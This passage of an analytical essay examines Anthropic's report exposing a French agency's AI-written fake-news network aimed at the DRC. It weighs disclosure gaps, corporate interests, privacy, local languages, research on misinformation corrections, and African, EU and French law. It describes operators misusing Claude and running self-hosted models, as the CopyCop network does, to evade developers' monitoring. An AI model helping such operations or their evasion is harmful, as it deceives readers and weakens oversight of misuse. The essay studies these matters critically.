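But the result depends on how one counts. Anthropic treats four separate Russian state media operations as one case and the three Iranian ones as another. If each operation had its own row, the table would have 14 rows, and the Russian and Iranian states would be behind eight of them, or 57 per cent instead of 33.

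None of the cases in the table comes from the United States. Anthropic may have found none, or none novel enough to publish, or it may have found some and left them out. Readers can't tell which from the table. Earlier platform disclosures had a similar gap. François and douek note that Facebook disclosed several domestic US campaigns, but Google and Twitter left them out of theirs, even where reporting had confirmed that the campaigns also ran on other platforms. Twitter's archive included only operations that the company could tie to a state.

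Readers also can't tell from the table what reflects Anthropic's choices and what reflects the limits of what it can detect. The company's customers are not spread evenly across the world, and its staff and software may be better at spotting manipulation in Russian than in Lingala.

Anthropic has published some totals for hacking, but its September report has no comparable figures for influence operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity from that work into standard categories. A count of influence operations by country would at least let a Congolese reader tell whether the DRC case was one of a few or one of hundreds.

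### Two companies, two vocabularies

A company's wording may also reveal what it wants readers to conclude from a case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, begins with the company's mission to build "democratic AI". It presents exposing such operations as a way to resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", a play on the Chinese Communist Party's phrase "socialism with Chinese characteristics". It also calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership.

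Both operations in OpenAI's report probably came from China, and both concerned the company's own business. In one, accounts posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and its X accounts were linked to other accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI needs many data centres, so a report that connects opposition to them with Chinese propaganda is useful to the company, even if all its facts are right. To its credit, OpenAI calls the argument over data centres legitimate and says the operators exploited existing concerns. It put the second operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and found no meaningful spread in the first. Americans who worry about their electricity bills could still find it harder to be taken seriously once people associate their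 complaints with Beijing.

Anthropic's section on influence operations is drier. It describes governments, firms, "domestic political operators" and an opposition movement in much the same terms, and says little about a contest between democracy and its enemies. That makes it easier for someone in Kinshasa to use, since they may not see the world as a competition between Washington and Beijing.

This comparison is weak evidence about the two companies in general, because it covers only one report and one section of another, on different subjects. OpenAI has also exposed people who praised the government of Rwanda, a US partner. Even a company that describes its cases in neutral language may have chosen them out of self-interest.

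### Evidence that stays inside the company

The second objection is that only the AI developer can inspect the most important evidence. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions.

Security specialists had made the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic report, from November 2025, on a hacking campaign that the company attributed to the Chinese state. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and pointed out that it contained no indicators that others could look for.

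The September 2026 report does better, giving outsiders enough indicators to test whether the sites in the French agency's network belong together. This answers part of the objection, whether or not the criticism caused the change.

The information companies withhold still matters, because companies make mistakes. François and douek describe how Twitter linked 228 accounts to Russia, then later found that a connection to Venezuela was more likely. An independent researcher had pointed out the inconsistency. Outsiders can do this much more easily when a company releases its data, as Twitter did in those years.

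Anthropic's report mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its list of trends, but its detailed account of the UAE case says only that the operator intended two people to deliver it. Anthropic says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The difference matters to those two people, who would have taken part in a deception if the first version is right. A researcher could watch recordings of the session, but would need the drafts to recognise the speeches.

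The best argument for keeping some evidence secret is that publishing prompts would expose private information about third parties and teach other operators how to avoid detection. This is a good reason not to post the evidence publicly, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from all outsiders.

### What does the company gain?

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, notes that Anthropic published its report while it was planning to go public. Investors may like that the company catches criminals, but a long list of crimes committed with its product could just as easily put them off.

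Combs mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. After the November 2025 report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Strict rules would be harder on free models than on a large company with lawyers. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta was giving away open models at the time.

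In the September report, Anthropic also accuses competing Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and copy Claude's capabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among those companies. Anthropic therefore uses the same report to warn the public about weapons and propaganda and to air a business grievance.

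None of this affects the Congolese case much. LKM doesn't compete with Anthropic, and an operation that had few real readers and that ordinary models could run does little to make AI look powerful.

Anthropic has a more specific interest in the region, having signed a three-year agreement with the government of Rwanda in February 2026. Anthropic says this was its first formal agreement with an African government to cover several sectors. It includes work with the health ministry on cervical cancer and malaria, and provides government software developers with Claude, training and credits. It also incorporates an earlier education agreement that included 2,000 Claude licences for teachers.

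Seven months later, Anthropic reported that a secret network had mostly taken the Congolese side against Rwanda. The account of the case doesn't mention the agreement.

There is no sign that the agreement influenced the finding. If Anthropic had wanted to please the Rwandan government, it would hardly have said twice that it found no evidence of direction by any government. It would be more worrying if the company had found a network on Rwanda's side and not reported it, and outsiders have no way to rule that out. Someone in Kinshasa who discovers the agreement by accident may well assume that Anthropic favoured Rwanda. Anthropic could easily have disclosed the agreement in one sentence.

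### Who gave the company this authority?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position because people expect them to decide what counts as safe behaviour and to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". He was speaking about AI misuse in general, but influence operations are a good example of the problem because they involve politics.

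LKM's case was fairly easy to judge. Anthropic's rules prohibit coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and few people would defend invented reporters on seventy connected websites. The exiled Iranian movement's operation was also clear-cut in one respect, since its members had Claude imitate a real activist and talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an imitation.

Other cases would be harder to judge. Suppose ten people in Goma, which M23 fighters captured in 2025, run anonymous accounts that report abuses by the rebels. They agree on what to post and when, use false names, and ask Claude to vary the wording so that their style doesn't identify them. Much of this resembles the behaviour of a paid network. Someone at Anthropic in San Francisco would have to decide whether they were hiding their identities to deceive readers or to protect themselves from M23.

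If Anthropic made a mistake, those affected could appeal to the company, but they couldn't easily challenge it in a Congolese court or vote out the people who wrote the rules. A Congolese judge who wanted to see the prompts in the LKM case would probably need help from the US authorities, which can take years.

One argument for letting AI developers make these decisions is that businesses may choose their customers, and that Anthropic's ban removed nothing from the internet. Newspapers also expose wrongdoing, though nobody elects their editors. Letting a government decide could be worse, especially in a country whose media regulator has banned coverage of an opposition leader.

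This is a good defence of Anthropic's right to ban an account, but a weaker defence of its role as the main source of evidence about what happened. No rival has access to Claude's records, so none can check Anthropic's claims the way a newspaper's rivals can interview the same sources and contradict it.

### Is this digital colonialism?

Several scholars see a colonial pattern when a foreign company holds the best information about an African country. Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that Western technology companies seek the kind of control over social, political and cultural life that colonial governments once sought. The companies pursue it by owning the infrastructure people communicate through, and they are driven by profit rather than by a government.

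Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, gives the example of Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map where people live across most of Africa, using satellite images and computer vision. She objects that the company gave itself authority over what counts as legitimate knowledge of the continent's population. She writes that its talk of humanitarian aid and of connecting the unconnected reminded many Africans of colonisers who expected gratitude.

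She also worries about dependence. One source she quotes says that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, and that local production consists mostly of add-ons to foreign products. In later work, she and Esther Mwema apply the argument to undersea cables. Mozilla Foundation's *Proposed undersea cables in Africa exemplify digital colonialism* says that projects by Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, let them own infrastructure that carries up to 95 per cent of Africa's internet traffic.

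Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that digital rights activists from the Global South, as well as academics, developed the critique of digital colonialism. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano made a related argument that colonial hierarchies survived independence and that Western ways of thinking still discredit indigenous knowledge. Someone who shares his view might point to Jimmy Kande of the African whistleblower group PPLAAF, who complained about fake accounts defending a mining billionaire months before a London organisation documented them.

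Birhane's point about authority over knowledge fits the DRC case quite well. Anthropic decided that the network existed, which articles were about the DRC, whose side they took and how far they spread, and it mentions no Congolese involvement in any of those decisions.

The idea of extraction fits Anthropic's disclosure badly, because Anthropic took nothing from the Congolese by reading the prompts it used as evidence. Those prompts came from a French agency that was trying to deceive people, some of them African, whereas Facebook's map used data about Africans.

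In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian objects more broadly that the language of empire is better at stirring emotion than at explaining how technology companies work. Colonial rule was obvious to the people who lived under it, while the collection of personal data is mostly invisible. That difference is especially stark in Congo, where the regime of King Leopold II of Belgium forced people to gather rubber and millions died.

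Slobodian also says that critics forget the local middlemen through whom empires ruled, and the real benefits that users get from technology. If a politician or businessman in Kinshasa paid the agency, a story about foreigners manipulating the Congolese would leave out the person who ordered the operation. As for benefits, Rwanda's government chose to work with Anthropic because it wants better schools and hospitals, and its technology minister stressed that the project would follow "our context". Birhane could accept much of this, since she says she is rejecting a business model, not AI in general or even AI from the West.

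García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) find the idea useful but would limit the term to arguments that trace a continuity with historical colonialism. They recommend "data extractivism" where the term is only a metaphor.

"Dependence" is probably the better word for the Congolese case because it describes the practical problem. People in the DRC could have found the fake sites without Anthropic, but they rely on the company to learn what the operators asked Claude to write. They would still depend on it even if it were entirely honest and well-intentioned. A Congolese AI company might be just as selective about what it disclosed, but Congolese courts and reporters could at least put pressure on it.

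### CopyCop and the models nobody watches

A developer can only investigate people who use its service. CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, avoids this scrutiny by running AI models on its own machines. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports evidence from 2025 that the network uses uncensored models based on Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download. Meta can't see what the operators ask for, refuse a request or ban them.

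The network has more than 300 websites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. That is over four times as many as the French agency had. The network also seems to have far more real readers. Recorded Future says the network's targeted stories regularly get high rates of genuine engagement, with help from pro-Russian influencers.

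CopyCop mainly targets Western countries, but Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* reports that it has begun to publish in Swahili and other new languages. Swahili is the most common national language in the eastern DRC, where the war is. Nothing suggests that the network has written about that war, but if it did, no AI developer would be able to notice.

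Researchers discovered all this from outside by studying the websites. Their method works whichever model the operators use, so it would also have worked on the French agency's sites if anyone had looked at them.

The gap skews developers' reports towards operators who were careless or found a commercial service more convenient, and the reports miss those who set up their own model. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI finds it ironic that the two Chinese operations in its June report used ChatGPT instead.

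A ban may also lead operators to switch to other models. LKM mostly needed a model that could rewrite news articles in about 20 languages, and free models can now do that well enough, so the agency could start again without Anthropic seeing it. Bans can still help, since switching takes time and skill, and some operators will give up or make new mistakes. But if developers expose fewer operations in future, that would not prove that there were fewer of them.

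### The people whose messages get read

To find LKM's network, Anthropic had to examine what a customer had typed. It can do the same with any other user, including journalists, lawyers and dissidents.

The case of the exiled Iranian opposition movement shows how much investigators can learn. Anthropic describes the group's internal approval process, the instructions in its AI agent's memory and its references to "our contract". It also knows the group analysed about 51,944 archived messages from its conversations with contacts and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Those people hadn't agreed to Anthropic's terms of service. Some may have said things that could get them arrested, and a US company may now hold a copy of their words, as well as the group.

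Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not say what it shared with which authorities in this case. There is no sign that any of it reached the Iranian government, but a dissident has to worry about leaks, hackers and court orders as well as the company's intentions.

Congolese journalists have similar reasons to be careful, as Stanis Bujakera's six months in jail showed. A reporter with a leaked intelligence memo might ask Claude to summarise it, or to write three versions of the story for three newspapers. The French agency also rewrote one story for different audiences.

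Even a very accurate filter would flag many innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million users, 100 of whom run influence operations. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. That adds about 1,000 people, so more than nine in ten flagged users are innocent. The real rates are unknown, but influence operators are surely a tiny minority of users, so any developer would face this problem. Staff would have to read at least part of the flagged users' conversations to find out who was innocent.

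The companies have a strong reply to this, which is that some of the people they catch are doing far worse things to dissidents' privacy. Anthropic also banned an operator aligned with the Chinese government who used Claude to process messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and to look for Uyghurs in Syria whom China could recruit as informants. The operator noted which of these Uyghurs had money troubles or family still in Xinjiang. If Anthropic had never examined its users' activity, that work could have continued.

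AI companies' monitoring probably protects more dissidents than it harms, as long as the companies store what they find securely and limit who sees it. Users have to trust that the companies do this, because they can't see how many conversations staff open by mistake or how long the companies keep copies.

People who don't want to trust an AI company can run a model on their own computer, as CopyCop does, so that no company can read their notes. A reporter in Bukavu would need a good computer, reliable electricity and some technical skill to do this, and a US company's chatbot is much easier to get.

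## What can affected communities learn from such reports, and what would serve them better?

Three people in the DRC might want to use Anthropic's report. One lives in rebel-held Goma and gets her news from the radio and from relatives on WhatsApp. Another edits a news site in Kinshasa and worries that his reporters have copied something from one of the fake outlets. The third works for a Congolese fact-checking service and wants to warn the public. All three would probably ask the same four questions.

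| Question | What the report offers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites were fake? | A sample of the roughly 70 domains, with their X accounts | The editor and the fact-checker, in part |
| Which claims were false? | The general themes of the 318 articles on the DRC | Nobody |
| Who paid? | The name of the agency, and a suspicion about its clients | All three, with caution |
| What should people do now? | Technical indicators for other companies | The fact-checker |

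The editor could search his archive for the sample domains in a few minutes. Finding nothing would not rule out articles from the sites that Anthropic left out, which may pose most of the danger. Anthropic chose the sample to cover different regions, and the articles on the DRC were spread across the network. It offers the indicators "to support action by other industry partners", which seems to mean other technology companies. It is unclear who has the full list, but a newsroom could ask for it.

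The fact-checker has a harder problem, since Anthropic's text quotes no headline or sentence from the Congolese articles. An ordinary fact-check identifies the item it debunks. In July 2026 a video circulating on WhatsApp supposedly showed the massacre of newly trained Congolese soldiers who had fled the fighting against M23. Radio Okapi's *Une opération policière RSA, présentée à tort comme un massacre de militaires* (2026) repeats the claim, calls it false and explains that a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, placed the video in South Africa. Anyone who received the video can recognise it from that description, but Anthropic's text gives people who read the French agency's articles no such way to recognise them.

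Global Witness likewise quoted the claim it was disputing in its investigation of the articles about Dan Gertler, carried by allAfrica. Many of the French agency's articles were slanted rather than false, but Anthropic could still have printed two or three of the originals next to the versions the operators ordered. Most readers would see within a minute how the articles had been slanted. Anthropic presumably has both texts, since the operators had to show Claude an article before it could rewrite it.

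### A report in English for people who listen to the radio

The 154-page report is in English and has only about a thousand words on this network. The editor works in French, and the resident of Goma probably speaks Swahili at home. French speakers got the main facts from journalists instead. RFI's story on PressAfrik gives the number of articles, their usual slant, the agency's name and the missing clients in two sentences.

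The resident of Goma may never see that either. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. They also cite Afrobarometer surveys in 38 African countries, where radio was still the most widely used source of news.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that when teachers, pastors or presenters pass an online story on to people who are offline, clues to its origin may disappear. If a presenter reads out an article from a fake site, his listeners never see the domain name, so a list of domains doesn't help them, though it could help the presenter if somebody sent it to him before the programme.

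Editors and presenters are the most useful people to warn, even when the aim is to protect people who have never used a web browser.

### Was anyone in the DRC told?

There is no public sign that Anthropic notified a Congolese newsroom, fact-checker or public body, though it may have done so privately. No Congolese body is known to have responded to the report.

The case of Malaysia, the target of the Turkish company's operation in the same report, shows that a government may get little by asking for details. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sought more information from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026). The communications ministry said it would decide on its next steps after hearing from the company, according to *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*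 (2026), an AFP story on the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet.

On 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic published the report, the regulator was still waiting for the company's response. Morden (2026), in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, reports that an opposition member complained in parliament that the deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, had given the same answer on 11 November. Teo replied that she could only say more if there were new developments.

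This is only the Malaysian government's account. It isn't clear when the regulator first wrote or what it asked for, and Anthropic may have legal reasons not to hand customer records to a foreign government. But Malaysia still had nothing beyond the public report, despite having a well-established regulator and a parliament pressing for answers, and a fact-checker in Kinshasa would have less leverage.

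### Does exposure help, or does it breed distrust?

A warning about 70 fake news sites could make people more careful. It could also lead them to think all news is fake, which would help anyone who wants them to ignore real news outlets such as Radio Okapi.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people in Africa react to learning about a particular influence operation. The nearest research is about fact-checks, warnings and news coverage of misinformation. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports online survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw fact-checks, others saw tips for spotting false stories, and others saw news coverage of misinformation, which is the closest of the three to an article about Anthropic's report. All three reduced belief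 in false claims, but also in true ones.

When most news is true, a general alarm about fake news can leave people worse informed even though it protects them from some lies. Suppose the Goma resident hears 100 reports in a month, 90 of them true. At first she believes 80 per cent of the true ones and half of the false ones, so she makes 23 mistakes by rejecting 18 true reports and accepting five false ones. After a frightening programme about fake news, she believes 70 per cent of the true reports and 20 per cent of the false ones. She now makes 29 mistakes, 27 of them by rejecting true reports. These numbers are invented, and some mistakes matter far more than others, as in Tshopo, where a single false belief about health workers got four people killed.

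African studies suggest that the form of the message matters. Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, asked about 15,000 Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria which posts about COVID-19 they would share. Prompting people to consider accuracy lowered their intention to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5 per cent of the original level. Warning labels and links to related articles had no measurable effect. The gain is small, and what people said they would share may differ from what they actually share.

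A Zimbabwean experiment found larger effects. For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with a local civil society organisation whose WhatsApp newsletter had about 27,000 subscribers. They randomised when subscribers received messages correcting myths about COVID-19, then surveyed 864 people. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The subscribers had chosen to hear from this organisation, so they may have been unusually willing to believe it.

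In a South African experiment by Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025), people received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants became better at recognising false stories, including ones the fact-checkers had not covered. Short text messages worked better than podcasts.

Together, these studies support short, specific corrections from a sender people already know. A long English report from San Francisco is very different. But the experiments in Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe dealt with COVID-19, and people may find corrections about a war much harder to accept. Someone in Goma who distrusts the Congolese government could dismiss even a short correction from Kinshasa.

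Advice on spotting AI-written text would probably help affected communities least. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that produced more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. If readers can't tell which articles are AI-written, the names of the sites involved would help them more.

### Better disclosure and what it would cost

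Most of the changes that would help Congolese readers are cheap compared with the investigation Anthropic had already done.

| Change | Rough cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to local newsrooms before publication | A few days of staff time and a short delay | A leak |
| Summaries in French, Swahili and Lingala | A few hundred dollars | A misleading translation |
| The full list of domains and accounts | Almost nothing | A false accusation against an innocent site |
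| An archive of the articles for researchers | Staff time and legal advice | Copyright claims and renewed circulation |
| A chance for the agency to reply | One or two weeks | The operators delete evidence |

If Anthropic had sent the list to three Congolese newsrooms two weeks before publishing the report, the newsrooms could have searched their archives, saved copies of the fake sites and asked the ministries whether anybody had met the invented journalists. They could then have published their own reports in Congolese languages on 10 September, with facts Anthropic did not have.

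Choosing the newsrooms would be the difficult part. At least ten Congolese sites had published the misleading story about Gertler, and a company in San Francisco might not know which outlets to trust. Code for Africa or another African organisation could suggest recipients. Warning the government early would be riskier while the client's identity is unknown, because an official might be the client or know him.

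Translating a thousand words into three languages would cost perhaps 300 to 600 dollars at ordinary professional rates. Claude could draft the translations, but a native speaker should check them. Schroeder and colleagues report large and uneven gaps in language models' performance between English and African languages. A summary that mistranslated "mostly supported the government's position" as "worked for the government" would be worse than no summary.

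Publishing the full list of 70 sites is harder to object to. Anthropic already alters the sample domains it prints so that they don't work as links, and it could do the same for the rest. It should be sure of each site, as it presumably was when it counted them, because a small newspaper listed by mistake could lose its readers and advertisers.

An archive would matter most once the sites go offline. The text of 8,913 articles is easy to store, but many were rewritten from real journalists' work, and the original newspapers might object to another copy. Anthropic could give researchers access on request instead of publishing the archive. It could also contact the journalists whose work the operators rewrote, some of whom may be Congolese and have their own reason to know where their reporting ended up.

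LKM Company deserved a chance to answer before Anthropic publicly named it. By the time of publication, Anthropic had already banned the agency and could have saved copies of the websites, which weakens the usual objection that a warning lets a suspect destroy evidence. Anthropic could have published LKM's answer or said that LKM had not replied. French law also gives people named online a right of reply, so LKM could probably demand one from a French news site that repeated the accusation.

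### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers face a similar question when they find a flaw in a program. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on reluctant developers, and the secrecy protects users until they can install the fix.

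Anthropic could borrow the fixed deadline, since up to nine months may have passed between its ban on the agency and its report. A rule such as "we publish within 60 days of a ban unless an investigation is still running" would let readers in the DRC know what to expect and make the company explain any longer delay.

The comparison with software flaws fails because a company can fix a flaw on a million computers overnight, but nobody can remove an idea from a million readers' minds. Publishing a software flaw early can also cause new attacks, because criminals may not have known about it. The people behind a fake news network already know what they are doing, but their readers don't. Each week of delay therefore harms readers, unless investigators use the time to find more of the network.

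It is also fairly clear that whoever maintains a program should hear about a flaw in it first, but nobody has that role for the news in eastern Congo. The regulator in Kinshasa, the authorities that M23 has installed in Goma and the editors of rival papers could all claim to speak for the public, and several of them are parties to the war.

### What could African rules require?

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2025), a body of the African Union, adopted Resolution 630 on 11 March 2025. In *Why Africa Is Sounding the Alarm on Platforms' Shift in Content Moderation*, Ayalew (2025) explains that Meta, YouTube and others had announced a move towards user-written notes and were cutting back on professional fact-checking. The resolution calls for African access to technology companies' data "on a par with the highest standards in other regions". Ainembabazi, writing for the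 African digital policy group CIPESA, interprets this to mean that researchers, regulators and civil society should have access.

This would help the fact-checker a great deal if companies had to comply, but so far they don't. The resolution asks the Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression to write guidelines that help states monitor the platforms. In *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa*, Topsy-Sonoo (2026) reported in May 2026 that she was still developing them and inviting contributions. Moxii Africa, a media monitoring group that supports her work, held a closed meeting with African regulators and an open consultation.

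A second set of guidelines, on access to data generally, was further along. Topsy-Sonoo had published a draft that stresses access to platform data for public-interest research, and the Commission took comments until 14 July 2026. There is no sign that the Commission had adopted either set by early December.

Even the finished guidelines will be "soft law", meaning standards that states should follow but that no court can directly enforce against a US company. Their wording will still matter, because if they cover only platforms, Anthropic could reasonably say that they are about X and Facebook. A provision that AI developers should notify people in the countries an operation targets would fit this case much better.

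Making states the monitors also poses a danger, because it would give the Congolese government a stronger claim to information about people who use AI to criticise it. Independent researchers would need a right of access that does not go through the ministry.

### What do European and French rules require?

LKM is based in France, so European law can reach the agency more easily than Congolese law can. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because the company obstructed researchers' access to public data.

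The Act's right of access to platform data doesn't cover research on harm in the DRC. But the network also targeted France, so a European university could ask X for data on the accounts aimed at French readers, and its findings might well expose the same operators' work on Congo. The law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a threat report or tell anyone in Kinshasa what it has found.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering what the agency did. Under the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. A business established in the EU has this duty wherever its readers live, so in principle it would protect readers in Bukavu as well as Paris. The duty doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, too late for almost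 everything the network could have written with Claude. Even with a label, readers would have learned only that a machine wrote the article, not who ordered it.

The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful models to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. A network with hardly any real readers would probably not qualify, and even if it did, the report would go to Brussels.

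French law may offer a simpler tool. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) lists provisions that prosecutors can use against information manipulation, including 17 articles of the penal code and a dozen from the 1881 press law. The press law's offence of false news would be hard to apply here, because prosecutors would have to prove a falsehood, and a slanted account of a real bridge closure may not contain one.

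Rules that require publishers to identify themselves avoid that problem. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that a separate network of 139 Kremlin-linked French-language sites broke French law by naming no owner or giving invented company names. If the agency's sites also hid their publisher, a prosecutor could act without deciding what is true about the war in Congo. No French authority is known to have opened such a case.

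### Why the Congolese digital code is a poor remedy

Congolese law has the opposite fault of giving the authorities a great deal of power over what people say. Article 360 of the digital code, on false information, lets courts impose a fine of up to a million Congolese francs (about 400 dollars) in addition to the prison term or instead of it, according to the CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms.

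The 2023 press law goes further in wartime. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) quotes a section that applies the code of military justice to false news that is published in bad faith and has "hindered the war effort of the nation". In 2022, Congolese media representatives had recommended that the government decriminalise press offences, but CPJ says the advice was apparently ignored.

Suppose the fact-checker publishes an accurate story saying that a secret network has been promoting the government's line on Rwanda. An angry official could still call it false and say that it weakens the army's morale. The fact-checker would then have to defend herself, while the agency's staff would be safe in France.

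On 3 September 2026, a week before Anthropic's report appeared, the communications minister, Patrick Muyaya, warned people who spread or encourage insults on social media. He said the government was taking all necessary measures to stop people who produce harmful content, and that these would apply to Congolese people at home and abroad, according to Radio Okapi's *RDC : le Gouvernement met en garde contre les auteurs d’insultes sur Internet* (2026). Insults are much easier to find than hidden sponsors, and measures aimed at Congolese people would not cover a French agency. The media regulator, the CSAC, has also warned about TikTok accounts that it accuses of disinformation and terrorist propaganda, according to *Le CSAC met en garde contre des comptes TikTok accusés de désinformation* on mediacongo.net, but it has made no known statement about the 70 fake sites.

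Such a law may have weakened press freedom in Benin, which also punishes false information about a person online with up to six months in prison. After the law came in, the country fell from 78th place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking in 2017 to 112th in 2023, according to Global Voices' *Benin punitive online journalism legislation poses setback to press freedom* (2023). Other things may have contributed to the fall, but Amnesty International's Benin section says the authorities use the law to pursue journalists and opponents.

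A narrower Congolese rule could require professional news sites to name their owners and paid political articles to carry their sponsor's name. It should exempt individuals, because someone reporting M23's abuses from Goma may need a false name to stay alive.

### Protection in layers

Schroeder and colleagues argue that no single measure will be enough and propose safeguards at several levels, from AI models and platforms to local media and regional bodies. Their paper is about future AI swarms and uses Mali and Ethiopia as its cases, so the proposals need some adjustment for Congo.

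The researchers want platforms to look for signs of coordination, such as synchronised posting, rather than judge what is true. This approach suits the French agency's network well, because articles appearing within three minutes of each other were a better clue than anything the articles claimed. The researchers also want independent access to platform data and detection standards that work in African contexts.

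The researchers suggest that platforms could limit large numbers of fake accounts by using proof that an account belongs to a real person. The 250 commenting accounts would have been harder to create under such a system. But a database that connects names to accounts would be dangerous in a city that has changed hands in a war. The researchers would let people prove they are real while posting under a pseudonym.

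Proposals to support local media include money and training for fact-checkers, partnerships with community radio, material in local languages and physical protection for journalists. Money alone may not be enough. The cited research from Mali and Ethiopia found that pressure can push fact-checkers away from sensitive political claims. The Ethiopian government has also used the language of fact-checking for its own messages, so a page labelled a fact-check isn't automatically trustworthy.

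Their most ambitious idea is a regional early-warning network, especially for elections and ceasefire talks. They suggest that the African Union and the regional blocs ECOWAS and IGAD could extend their existing work on elections, mediation and cybersecurity. The DRC belongs to neither ECOWAS nor IGAD. It belongs to the East African Community, but so does Rwanda, and each government would have a reason to block warnings about propaganda that helped its own side. Independent newsrooms and universities in several countries might run the network better, with the African Union in a supporting role.

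Exposure can also provoke governments. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. In February 2026 Gabon suspended the main social networks, reportedly to stop false information, and Topsy-Sonoo asked the government to restore them. A warning network would therefore need a way to reach people during a shutdown. In the DRC, FM radio would be the obvious choice, and the resident of Goma already listens to it.
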